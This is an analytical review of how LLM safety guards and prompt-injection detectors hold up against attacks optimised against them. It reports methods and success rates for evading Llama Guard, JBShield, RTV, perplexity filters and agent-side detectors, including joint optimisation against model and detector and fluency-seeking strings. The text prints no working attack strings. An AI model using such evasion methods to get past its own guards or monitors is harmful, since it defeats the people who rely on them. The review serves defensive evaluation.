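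In mathematics, an upper bound is a value that a quantity cannot exceed. Let A be the set of strings that an attacker may add to a harmful text xᵢ, let n be the number of texts, and let the square bracket equal 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The worst-case miss rate is

W = (1/n) Σᵢ max over a in A of [s(xᵢ + a) < t].

The worst-case miss rate, W, counts every text for which at least one string in A gets past the guard. GCG tries only a tiny fraction of A, so it may not find a string that works, and it can't count a text for which none exists. The 72% miss rate measured with GCG is therefore a lower bound on W for those 100 prompts. The guard's miss rate against a practical attacker is also at most W, but could be higher or lower than 72%.

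W exceeds 72% by an unknown amount. Running the same search for longer might add little, because most of the successful searches finished well within Chi and colleagues' small budget. A different optimiser could add much more. In *Claudini*, the success rate against gpt-oss-safeguard varied between 30% and 80% depending on the optimiser alone. Allowing the attacker to reword the request as well would enlarge A, which could raise W but not lower it.

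The 72% figure may overstate the danger to a complete system, because the test did not measure whether a protected model would have answered the prompts that got past the guard.

A true upper bound requires a proof that covers every string in A. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) mentions one defence with such a proof, erase-and-check. In its version for suffixes, the guard checks the full text, then checks it again with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to a chosen maximum. If the guard flags any version as unsafe, the software blocks the text. When the suffix is no longer than the maximum, one of these versions is the original request, so any request that the guard catches without the suffix is also caught with it. The miss rate under attack therefore cannot exceed the miss rate without an attack.

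That guarantee requires a lot of computation, with 21 checks per prompt to cover a 20-token suffix. Each check is also another chance of a false alarm. The proof covers only strings added at the end of a prompt. It doesn't cover reworded requests, because erasing tokens can't restore the original text.

### JBShield, attacked and rebuilt

Derya and Sunar applied GCG to a different kind of defence, and then rebuilt the defence and attacked it again. JBShield, published in 2025, is a detector that reads the protected model's activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. One of its scores measures how strongly the activations resemble those of harmful prompts as opposed to harmless ones. The other measures how strongly they resemble those of known jailbreaks as opposed to plain harmful prompts. JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores reach their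 thresholds:

g(x) = 1 if s₁(x) ≥ t₁ and s₂(x) ≥ t₂, and g(x) = 0 otherwise.

JBShield's developers reported that GCG attacks adapted to the detector had a 0% success rate on Llama-3-8B, a chat model from Meta. According to Derya and Sunar, the developers gave few details of the loss they used and released no code for the adapted attack. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the attacks failed because the detector was strong or because the attacks were weak.

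Derya and Sunar designed their own objective with two terms. One weakens the model's tendency to refuse, and the other lowers one of JBShield's two scores. Lowering one score is enough because JBShield flags a prompt only when both are high enough. They ran up to 600 GCG iterations on each of 100 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if JBShield did not flag the prompt and the judge from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals, rated the model's output unsafe. The result is therefore an attack success rate, which is not comparable with Meta's miss rates.

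In its main configuration, the attack on JBShield's detector succeeded on 47 of 100 prompts, or 53.4% of the 88 prompts for which the search produced a candidate suffix. JBShield also has a component that adjusts the activations of suspicious prompts to restore refusal. With that component, the attack succeeded on 30.7% of those 88 prompts.

The denominator also affects the comparison between objectives. When Derya and Sunar optimised only against refusal, JBShield caught nearly everything and 6 prompts succeeded. When they optimised only against the detector, the best version succeeded with 47 of 94 candidates. The combined objective also produced 47 successful prompts, so adding the refusal term did not increase the number of successes. They present its 53.4% success rate as an improvement on 50%, but the rate is higher only because there were fewer candidates.

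Recalibrating JBShield did not fix the weakness. Derya and Sunar repeated the attack with detectors calibrated on between 10 and 50 examples of each kind of prompt. The attack succeeded on between 38 and 59 of the 100 prompts, and its success rate did not fall steadily as the calibration set grew.

They then looked at the successful prompts and found that their activations were unusual when compared across several layers. They used this pattern to build a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It uses the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. RTV measures how closely the activations align with this direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives a list of 15 numbers, f(x). It then computes the Mahalanobis distance from this list to a group of ordinary prompts with mean μ and covariance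 Σ:

d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)).

Dividing by the covariance gives deviations more weight in directions where ordinary prompts vary little. RTV measures a text's distance from a group of harmless prompts and from a group of plain harmful prompts, and flags the text if both distances exceed a threshold. It therefore lets most plain harmful requests through and relies on the protected model to refuse them. Derya and Sunar set the threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts.

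At that threshold, RTV flagged all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had collected from their attacks on JBShield. These were transferred attacks that had not been optimised against RTV. They next gave the attacker full knowledge of RTV and the same limit of 600 iterations. The better of two new objectives succeeded on 7 of 100 prompts and used an average of 515 iterations per prompt, compared with 40 for the attack on JBShield.

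Derya and Sunar attribute the drop to a conflict between the attacker's goals. To make the model comply, the attack has to change the model's activations along the refusal direction, but to evade the detector, it has to keep their alignment with that direction looking normal at several layers at once. Derya and Sunar argue that a longer search would also fail on most of the remaining prompts, because the few successful attacks finished in 181 iterations on average.

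The new objectives include a term meant to draw the prompt towards the harmless group. As printed, the term becomes smaller as the prompt moves away from that group, so minimising the total with GCG would push the prompt in the wrong direction. In a pilot with several weights for this term, the smallest weight worked best. This would happen if the term was hindering the attack, but also if the two goals conflicted. The formula may be a misprint, because the sign in another of the paper's objectives contradicts the reported results. Derya and Sunar promise to release their code after peer review, which should settle the question. For now, the 53.4% against JBShield is much firmer evidence than the 7% against RTV.

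The 5% false positive rate is also lenient. At 1%, RTV caught only 81% of the old attack's prompts, and Derya and Sunar did not report results for the new attack. The lower rate requires a higher detection threshold, which is easier to evade, so the new attack's success rate would probably be above 7%.

RTV also did worse than JBShield on some attacks that were not adapted to either detector. It caught 58% of the prompts from PAIR, a method in which a language model rewrites the request, while JBShield caught 77%. On standard GCG, RTV caught 88% and JBShield 98%. JBShield had an advantage because its operator calibrates it with examples of each attack family and has to know which family to expect. All of these results come from one model, Llama-3-8B.

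### Guards released in 2025

No developer appears to have published a comparable white-box test for Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard or Granite Guardian.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports jailbreak tests of the models used as chatbots. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and checked whether the models gave unsafe answers. The smaller model's answers were safe in 92% to 96% of cases, depending on the category. These tests measure whether the model refuses to write harmful text, but an attacker trying to get past a guard needs it to mislabel the text it is checking. OpenAI considers jailbreak robustness less important for these models because it recommends them only for internal use, where end users don't talk to them directly, although the models still classify text from those users.

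Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) mainly reports scores on fixed benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter version's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks. For each benchmark, Qwen Team counted "controversial" texts as either safe or unsafe, whichever gave the higher score. A white-box test would have to fix that choice in advance. The attacker has to move the verdict all the way to "safe" if the operator blocks controversial texts, but only to "controversial" if the operator allows them, so the same attack will show a higher miss rate in the second case.

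The streaming version of Qwen3Guard would change the attack more fundamentally. It flags a response after two consecutive unsafe or controversial tokens, and it classifies each token using only the text up to that point. If the software stops the response at the first flag, a suffix after the harmful passage would come too late, although that position worked best against Llama Guard 3 Vision's response classification. An attacker would need to place a string earlier that keeps the verdicts safe throughout the passage.

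Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* presents Llama Guard 4 as a drop-in replacement for the 8-billion- and 11-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. The 2024 results may not carry over to the new guard, because it has a different base model. Llama Guard 4 also shares its tokenizer and image encoder with two of the chat models it may protect, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. This makes it easier to optimise one suffix, and perhaps one image, against both the guard and the chat model.

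Outside evidence on Granite Guardian comes from Young's comparison of ten guards, which also includes Qwen3Guard. The comparison uses a fixed set of 1,445 prompts, so it is a static test.

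## Tests with attacks that were not optimised against the guard

Most papers optimise GCG suffixes against a chat model and only then add a guard, so the guard faces a transferred attack. This is why many papers report that guards stop nearly all GCG attacks, while Chi and colleagues, who optimised their suffixes against the guard, raised the miss rate of Llama Guard 3 Vision on text prompts from 4% to 72%.

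### GCG suffixes made for a chat model

*IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight guards, including three sizes of its own model, also called IntentionReasoner. That model sorts prompts into four levels of harm, refuses the worst and rewrites borderline ones before the protected model answers. For the GCG test, Shen and colleagues optimised attacks for 50 harmful AdvBench requests on Qwen2.5-7B, then reused the resulting prompts on three other models. The table shows attack success rates.

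| Guard | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 4% | 10% | 2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 40% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IntentionReasoner, all three sizes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the zeros are weak evidence of how well the guards work, because few attacks succeeded even without a guard. Of the 50 prompts, two (4%) succeeded against Llama 3.1 and one (2%) against GPT-4o. A guard that missed half of all such attacks would still have a one in four chance of stopping both of those that worked on Llama 3.1.

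The Qwen column is more informative, because 39 attacks worked there without a guard and six of the eight guards stopped them all. Stopping all 39 is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 9%.

The four columns are also not separate tests of the guards, because the guards appear to have judged only the prompts, and the 50 prompts were the same each time. ShieldGemma must have missed at least 20 of them, since 40% of the attacks succeeded with Qwen. Those misses led to few successful attacks on the other models, which refused most of the prompts themselves. For Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, the success rate was the same with ShieldGemma as with no guard, so the 2% for GPT-4o is misleading as a measure of ShieldGemma's strength.

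The other guards probably did well because GCG leaves the harmful request in plain words before the suffix. AdvBench requests are openly harmful, and guards are trained on many like them. The search on Qwen did not reward suffixes for changing the guard's verdict, so the guard only had to recognise the request despite some odd text after it.

Results for disguised requests in the same comparison support this explanation. Shen and colleagues also tried ready-made prompts from ReNeLLM, an earlier attack that rewords the request. These prompts were not optimised against the guards either. With Qwen as the protected model, they succeeded 24% of the time behind Llama Guard 3, 40% behind GuardReasoner and 70% behind ShieldGemma.

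Llama Guard 3 was one of the guards under test, but it also judged whether the models' answers were harmful, so any harmful answer it failed to recognise counted as a failed attack in every row. A guard can also reach zero by flagging too many harmless requests. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, WildGuard flagged 75.4% and GuardReasoner 72.3%. Llama Guard 3 flagged 18.7%, which makes its zero on GCG more impressive.

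### The same guard in front of two models

Wang and colleagues measured the guard's miss rate alongside the attack success rate, which separates the guard's contribution from the model's. They optimised GCG suffixes for 100 harmful requests against Llama-3-8B, and again against Vicuna-13B, an older model that refuses much less. They tested guards on the resulting attacks. The table shows guards that judged the prompt. In it, "Llama Guard" means the original 2023 version and "Prompt Guard" means the first generation.

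| Guard | Miss rate, Llama-3 attacks | Attack success, Llama-3 | Miss rate, Vicuna attacks | Attack success, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13% | – | 89% |
| Llama Guard | 39% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Perplexity filter | 62% | 10% | 4% | 3% |
| Prompt Guard | 8% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| GuardReasoner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama Guard missed 39% of the attacks with both models, yet the attack success rate was 10% with Llama-3 and 37% with the other model. A paper that tested only Llama-3 could report that just 10% of GCG attacks succeeded, even though the guard had lowered the rate by only three points.

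Changing only the suffixes cut the perplexity filter's miss rate on the same 100 requests from 62% to 4%. Wang and colleagues do not explain why one set of suffixes was so much easier to catch. A claim that a guard "stops GCG" therefore means little unless the reader knows which model the search targeted.

For guards that classify the model's response, Wang and colleagues count a miss in this evaluation only when a harmful answer gets through, but they divide by all the attacks, including those the model refused. The miss rate of every response guard therefore equals its attack success rate. Llama Guard had a miss rate of 9% when it judged Llama-3's responses to GCG. Only about 13 of the 100 attacks produced a harmful answer, so it let through roughly nine of those 13, or 69%. Dividing by all the attacks makes response guards look better than prompt guards even when they catch a smaller share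 of what they should.

GuardReasoner stopped every GCG attack but almost none of the conversations produced by X-Teaming, an automated attack that adapts over several turns. X-Teaming succeeded in 92% of cases with Llama-3 and 94% with Vicuna. Conversation length explains part of this, because GuardReasoner also missed 74% of the prompts in ActorAttack, a fixed set of multi-turn attacks. However, TAP, which is also adaptive but revises a single prompt using the target's replies, succeeded only 3% to 5% of the time against GuardReasoner.

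Results for adaptive attacks can also vary greatly from run to run. TAP succeeded on 53% of requests to unguarded Vicuna and on 83% when the perplexity filter was switched on. The filter blocked none of TAP's prompts, so it can't have caused the increase. Single runs of such attacks are therefore a poor basis for ranking guards whose attack success rates differ by ten or twenty percentage points.

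### Typos, ciphers and known jailbreaks

An attacker can evade many guards with much less effort than a gradient search takes. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 guards against mutations and known attacks. Mutations alter how a request is written, for example through typos, disguised keywords, ciphers or veiled expressions. The known attacks included role-play, coding tasks and added tokens meant to make a model misbehave.

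Simple mutations evaded most of the guards, and a single adversarial token succeeded against them 44.5% of the time on average. Together with the zeros for GCG, these results show that the length or strangeness of an added string is a poor predictor of its effect. A long suffix made for a chat model may leave a guard's verdict unchanged even when a single token can reverse it.

When a guard misses a mutated prompt, the attacker benefits only if the protected model can still understand the request. A ciphered prompt that neither the guard nor the model can decode counts as a miss in a test of the guard, but it doesn't help the attacker. But most chat models easily understand misspelled requests, so a guard that misses them is likely to leave the system exposed.

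### Public prompts and new ones

Young took 1,300 of the prompts for the ten-guard comparison from public collections and wrote the other 145 for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that some guards may have learned the public prompts during training, and proposes judging guards mainly by how well they generalise to new prompts.

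Part of the drop in accuracy comes simply from the different shares of harmless prompts in the two sets. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. Accuracy counts harmless prompts let through as well as harmful prompts flagged, so a guard that labels nearly everything safe will score much higher on the public set than on the new one, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both.

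Young's figures allow the two effects to be separated. The breakdown by source adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445, but the stated totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts fit the reported accuracies. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 21.8% of the harmful prompts, or about 204. It classified 36 of the new prompts correctly. If it let through all ten harmless ones, it caught 26 of the 135 new harmful prompts (19%) and 178 of the 800 public ones (22%). On harmful prompts alone, its accuracy is then about three points lower on new prompts than on public ones, compared with the reported drop of 26 points.

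The last column of the table shows this calculation for each guard. The range covers every possible result on the ten harmless prompts, and a negative number means the guard did better on the new harmful prompts.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Reported drop (points) | Drop on harmful prompts only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
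| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

The mixture of prompts explains most or all of the drop for Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B, but almost none of it for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3. The drops for those three are also too large to be explained by sampling error, since Young puts the margin of error for the new prompts at about 8 points.

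The small drop for Granite Guardian 3.2 doesn't show that it is a strong guard, because it was right about half the time on both sets. A guard that classified prompts at random would show no drop. Granite Guardian 3.2 also wrongly flagged 25.7% of the harmless prompts, and a fair comparison would adjust each guard's threshold until all had the same false positive rate. The size of the drop helps spot inflated benchmark scores, but judging a guard's quality still requires its miss rate and false positive rate.

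### Contamination or harder prompts?

Contamination means that the training data included test prompts or close copies of them. It is plausible here because the largest public collection in the test contains jailbreaks posted online in 2022 and 2023, so guard developers have had years to include them in training sets.

However, the new prompts also differ in kind. Most public harmful prompts ask outright for something forbidden or use a well-known jailbreak, while many of Young's new prompts place the request in a business or research setting. Across all the guards, 96.8% of verdicts on the business prompts were wrong. Such prompts may be harder even for a guard whose developers never used the public collections.

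The top three guards on the public prompts are Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3, in that order, but the order reverses on the new prompts. A difference in difficulty alone should usually leave the ranking unchanged. The three guards' accuracies on harmless prompts are within four points of one another, so different thresholds probably don't explain the reversal either. The reversal suggests that Qwen3Guard is particularly suited to the public prompts, though not necessarily because it memorised test items.

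Disagreement about labels is another possible cause. Young's examples of the new prompts include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and a request for a refund after the deadline because of a death in the family. The expected verdict in these categories was "refuse". A guard trained on a list of serious harms could reasonably classify both prompts as safe. Young reports high agreement between annotators, but annotators can agree on what a company's chatbot should refuse even if a guard was trained to apply a different policy.

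A guard can also fit a benchmark closely without having trained on its test items. Shen and colleagues trained IntentionReasoner on the training portions of four of the six benchmarks they used to test it. The largest version had an overall F1 score of 99.4, while the best competing guard had 77.9. It scored just as well on the two benchmarks that did not contribute training data, so training on the other four does not fully explain its high score. The scoring rules also helped, because a competitor was marked wrong whenever it labelled a harmless prompt harmful, while IntentionReasoner was marked wrong only if it gave such a prompt the most severe of its four labels.

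Separating contamination from difficulty would require testing the guards on newly written requests as blunt as the public ones, and on public requests reworded in a business setting. Difficulty would be the better explanation if the guards caught the new blunt requests as often as the public ones, and contamination would be the better explanation if they missed many more of the new ones. Young did not run this comparison and acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination.

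Whatever the cause, the result matters when choosing a guard because attackers don't have to use prompts from a public collection. A guard that catches 90% of those prompts may catch only a third of prompts of another kind.

### Guards that answer the prompt

Young also found that two guards sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it, a failure Young calls "helpful mode". Nemotron Safety Guard did this in 13.6% of its outputs and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Granite Guardian once responded to a request for an example of fake news by writing the article. Young suspects that safety training had not fully replaced the habits of the general assistants from which these guards were built.

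Young describes this as worse than an ordinary miss because the guard itself produces harmful text. In most systems, though, users never see the guard's output. Software checks it for a label, so the consequence depends on how the software handles a missing label. If it treats a missing label as "safe", a prompt that triggers helpful mode gets past the guard. If it treats it as "unsafe", the software blocks that prompt, along with any harmless prompt that also triggers helpful mode.

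The problem may extend beyond the long answers that Young counted. Granite Guardian 3.2 correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and labelled 12.5% safe, so for about 38% it gave no verdict that Young's software could read. For this guard, the miss rate depends more on how unreadable outputs are counted than on how many harmful prompts it labelled safe.

Some of these failures may come from the test setup. When Young tried the guards with instructions written in other developers' formats, between 13% and 21% of Nemotron's outputs were unreadable. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the format, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point. An operator could avoid unreadable outputs by comparing only the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as the guard's first token, though the resulting verdict could still be wrong.

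### Attacks strengthened against the model alone

Some test sets contain attacks that researchers revised after seeing them fail. Whether these attacks are adaptive depends on what the researchers were trying to defeat. Gupta and Tembey (2026) show this for indirect prompt injection in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, a preprint from the security company Operant AI. They tested five detectors that read the protected model's internal signals instead of using a separate guard model.

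They collected 2,000 injections for each of two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They then rewrote some of the injections that had failed and replaced them with rewritten versions that made the model obey. This raised the number of successful attacks from 747 to 800 on Qwen and from 335 to 569 on Gemma. The attacker never saw a detector's score and learned only whether the model had followed the injected instruction.

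The table shows how well each detector separated the attacks from 1,000 harmless inputs. The figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | What it measures | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Shift of attention away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
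| Exposure probe | Signs of an injection just before the response | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | Resemblance of outside text to a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | Attack-related concepts in the activations | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | Difference between clean and injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Of the five detectors, PIShield and J-Lens did worse on the attacks that succeeded against the model, and the other three did better. An attack's success against the model is therefore a poor guide to whether it will evade a particular detector.

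Gupta and Tembey offer an explanation based on what each detector measures. An obvious injection gives PIShield a strong signal, but the model may also recognise it and refuse to follow it. A subtler injection gives a weaker signal and is more likely to work. Attention Tracker measures something closer to whether the model obeys, since a model has to use the injected text to follow the instruction in it.

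These results do not isolate the effect of strengthening the attacks, because rewritten attacks make up only 7% of the successes on Qwen and 41% on Gemma. The groups may also differ in wording, length or source. The comparison still shows why Attention Tracker's 0.949 does not measure robustness. An attacker who targeted this detector would look for instructions that the model obeys with a smaller shift in attention. Gupta and Tembey did not test such attacks and leave them to future work.

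The table also shows that failed attacks can inflate a detector's score. PIShield's overall AUROC on Gemma was 0.935, but more than 70% of the attacks had failed, and its AUROC on the successful ones was 0.821. J-Lens was close to chance on the successful attacks. The same problem affects GCG tests in which only 4% of the attacks work without a guard, because a high detection rate there comes almost entirely from attacks that the model would have refused anyway.

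### The arithmetic of two layers

Developers often present a guard and a model's own refusals as two layers of defence, and multiply their failure rates. Suppose a model complies with 200 of 1,000 attacks and its guard misses 100 of the 1,000. If the failures are independent, the guard misses 10% of the 200 attacks that work on the model, so 20 of the 1,000 attacks (2%) get through.

Independence is an assumption. With the same two failure rates, anywhere from 0 to 100 attacks could get through, depending on how many of the guard's misses are attacks that work on the model. For a fixed set of attacks, the total can't exceed 10%, because the guard misses no more than that.

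An attacker who optimises against both layers can exceed that limit by raising the guard's miss rate. The attacker starts with the 200 attacks that work on the model and revises each one until the guard also misses it. If every revision succeeds and the model still complies, all 200 attacks (20%) get through and the guard adds no protection. In practice some revisions will weaken the attack on the model, so the rate can approach 20%, but not every attacker will reach it. An attacker who also improves the attack on the model could exceed 20%.

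Wang and colleagues' data can be used to check the independence assumption on fixed attacks. The next table shows results for the original Llama Guard used as a prompt classifier. The first two rows cover 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, and the last two cover the 100 GCG attacks on each model.

| Attacks | Model | Success without a guard | Guard's miss rate | Success predicted by independence | Success observed |
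|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected prompts | Llama-3 8B | 7.8% | 56.3% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| Collected prompts | Vicuna 13B | 47.4% | 56.3% | 26.7% | 19.4% |
| GCG | Llama-3 8B | 13% | 39% | 5.1% | 10% |
| GCG | Vicuna 13B | 89% | 39% | 34.7% | 37% |

On the collected prompts, multiplying the guard's miss rate by the model's attack success rate underestimates the danger for Llama-3 and overestimates it for Vicuna. The guard missed 56.3% of these prompts overall, but about 79% of those that worked on Llama-3 and 41% of those that worked on Vicuna. One possible reason is that only well-disguised prompts get past Llama-3's own training, and the same disguise gets them past the guard. Vicuna complies with many blunter prompts that the guard catches easily. If so, multiplying the rates is most misleading for well-trained models, which developers are most likely to deploy.

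These errors come from attacks that were not optimised against the guard, and deliberate attacks on both layers have produced larger ones. *PRP* (2024) reported that attacks on guarded models regained much of their success once the attacker took the guard into account. *STACK* (2026) raised attack success against a guarded system from 0% to 71%, and reached 33% without access to the target system. *STACK* recommends that defenders give the same refusal whichever component blocked a request, and hide differences in response time that could reveal which one it was. This makes it harder for attackers to tell the layers apart and defeat them one by one.

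## Gradient-optimised injections against agents and their detectors

An injection against a guarded agent must make the agent do something its user never asked for, and it must also look harmless to the detector that reads the tool result first. An attacker with the weights of both models can search for such a text by lowering a weighted sum of two losses, as in an attack on a chat model and its guard. Here the first loss is low when the agent is likely to start calling the attacker's chosen tool, and the second is low when the detector is likely to label the text harmless.

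Someone who optimises a jailbreak suffix writes the whole message that contains it, but an injection is surrounded by the user's request, the descriptions of the agent's tools and the rest of the web page or email. The attacker usually knows little about this surrounding text, and a string optimised for one user's request may fail with another.

In other ways the attacker's job is easier. An agent calls a tool by writing its name in a fixed format, so the opening words that GCG aims for can be the harmful act itself. A simple program can then check whether the act happened. The attacker also has less to hide from the detector, because the planted instruction is often harmless on its own.

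### Eight defences on two small agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences against strings optimised for each one. They drew 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 injections in tool results. In half of the 100 cases, the injected instruction harms the user directly, for example by moving money. In the other half, the agent has to fetch private data and send it to the attacker, which takes two tool calls.

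One agent ran on Vicuna-7B and was prompted to alternate between written reasoning and tool calls. The other ran on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained partly on tool calls. With no defence and no optimised string, the injections succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama.

Three of the defences are detectors:

- a trained classifier, Protect AI's DeBERTa model, which flags a tool result when its score exceeds 0.5
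- a prompted model, for which Zhan and colleagues asked the agent's own language model whether the tool result contained an injection
- a perplexity filter, which uses the agent's own language model to compute perplexity

Four other defences change what the agent reads by adding a warning to its instructions, putting delimiters around the tool result, repeating the user's request after it, or paraphrasing the outside text. The eighth fine-tunes the agent on injections it had already resisted. Zhan and colleagues did not test the delimiters or the repeated request on Llama, whose conversation format already separates tool results from the rest. That left 14 combinations of agent and defence.

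They optimised a separate string for each case and placed it beside the injected instruction. Against the warning, the delimiters, the repeated request and the fine-tuned agent, they lowered only the agent's loss, with the defence switched on. They lowered both the agent's loss and the detector's loss against the trained classifier and the prompted model. They searched for text that would still work after rewriting to defeat paraphrasing, and for text that read naturally to defeat the perplexity filter.

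The optimised injections succeeded in more than half of the cases in all 14 combinations. With a defence in place, the average of the published success rates for the two kinds of attack rose from 36% to 79% on Vicuna and from about 4% to 72% on Llama. Some individual results are less certain. Success against paraphrasing on Llama was 54%, but with 100 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 64%, so the true rate could be below half.

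### Detection before and after optimisation

The table shows how often each detector flagged the injections. Plain injections contain only the malicious instruction, and optimised ones also contain the string made for that detector.

| Detector | Agent | Plain injections flagged | Optimised injections flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Vicuna | 61% | 1% |
| Trained classifier | Llama | 61% | 10% |
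| Prompted model | Vicuna | 34% | 0% |
| Prompted model | Llama | 72% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna | 0% | 1% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama | 0% | 1% |

Flagged injections counted as failed attacks, so the trained classifier kept the success rate of plain injections to at most 39% on either agent. Optimisation removed nearly all of that protection and raised the success rate above 50%. The classifier and the agents split text into different tokens, but this did little to stop the attack because Zhan and colleagues alternated between steps that lowered the agent's loss and steps that lowered the detector's.

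When prompted to detect injections, Llama did much better than Vicuna on plain ones, but neither caught any of the optimised ones. Using the agent's own model as the detector saves an operator from running another model, but the attacker then needs the weights of only one model, and both losses use the same vocabulary.

Zhan and colleagues set the perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any tool result in the original attacks, so it caught no plain injections and could only catch added gibberish. It caught 65% of the attacks that carried ordinary GCG strings, which were optimised without regard to the filter. These attacks succeeded 24% of the time on Vicuna and 22% on Llama.

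To get past the filter, Zhan and colleagues used AutoDAN, a relative of GCG that builds its string from left to right and favours tokens that fit the preceding text. The attack success rate rose to 76% on Vicuna and 61% on Llama. The filter flagged only 1% of these injections, so nearly all the attacks that failed did so because the agent did not carry them out. A filter that stops most standard GCG strings may therefore miss almost all strings that are also optimised for fluency. The test covered only a filter that scores the whole tool result, not the stricter version that scores short windows. A readable string should have low perplexity in every window too, so scoring windows would probably help less than it does against gibberish.

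Zhan and colleagues did not measure how any of the defences affected harmless tasks, so their results don't show how many false alarms an operator would get by lowering the classifier's threshold to catch more of the optimised strings. Several defences also made Vicuna produce more unusable output, such as endless repetition. The test counted such output as a failed attack, so part of the apparent protection came from the agent malfunctioning.

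### Longer tasks and longer documents

The optimised strings succeeded less often when the attack took more than one step. Averaged over the defences, directly harmful instructions succeeded 90% of the time on Vicuna and 87% on Llama, while data theft succeeded 68% and 57% of the time. The search optimised the strings only for the agent's first action, the call that fetches the data, and not for sending the data on afterwards.

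Longer documents also made the search harder. Zhan and colleagues tested the Llama agent on 16 AgentDojo cases, which averaged 3,823 tokens of context, compared with 1,033 in InjecAgent. Optimised injections succeeded in nine cases with no defence, seven when the agent's instructions contained a warning, and five with the prompted detector in place.

This small test best isolates a detector's contribution, because the attacker optimised the text in every condition. In the main results, a rise from 9% without a defence to more than 50% with one occurs partly because the string gets past the defence and partly because it makes the agent more likely to follow the injected instructions. The AgentDojo figures suggest that the detector still stopped some optimised attacks, although a difference of four cases in 16 could easily be chance.

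The attacker in these tests had the weights of the agent and the detector, their exact prompts, and the user's upcoming request. Someone planting text on a public web page would rarely know that request. Each string took about half an hour on one data-centre graphics processor. That is little time for an attacker with one target, but 1,400 strings at that rate take about 700 hours, which helps explain why tests of this kind use small models and few cases. Zhan and colleagues did not test combinations of defences, which would require optimising one string against several losses at once.

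### A detector trained to be hijacked

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, built a detector that uses a language model's susceptibility to injections as the test. The software tells a separate detection model to repeat a random seven-character key and ignore the text that follows, and then supplies the suspect text. If the key is missing from the output, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. Write h for the detection model, k for the key and d(k) for the instruction to repeat it. The rule is

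g(x) = 1 (unsafe) if k does not appear in h(d(k), x), and g(x) = 0 (safe) otherwise.

The general method, known-answer detection, dates from 2022 and works poorly with an ordinary model, which may fail to repeat the key when the text is harmless or repeat it despite an injection. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the detection model to be easier to hijack. A model trained to resist injections makes a particularly bad detector of this kind. In their tests, two such models used as detectors missed 99% and 95% of optimised injections. In 5% and 4% of those misses, the same model carried out the injected task when working on the user's task. Whether a model follows an injection depends on its other instructions, so a text that does not hijack the detector can still redirect the agent.

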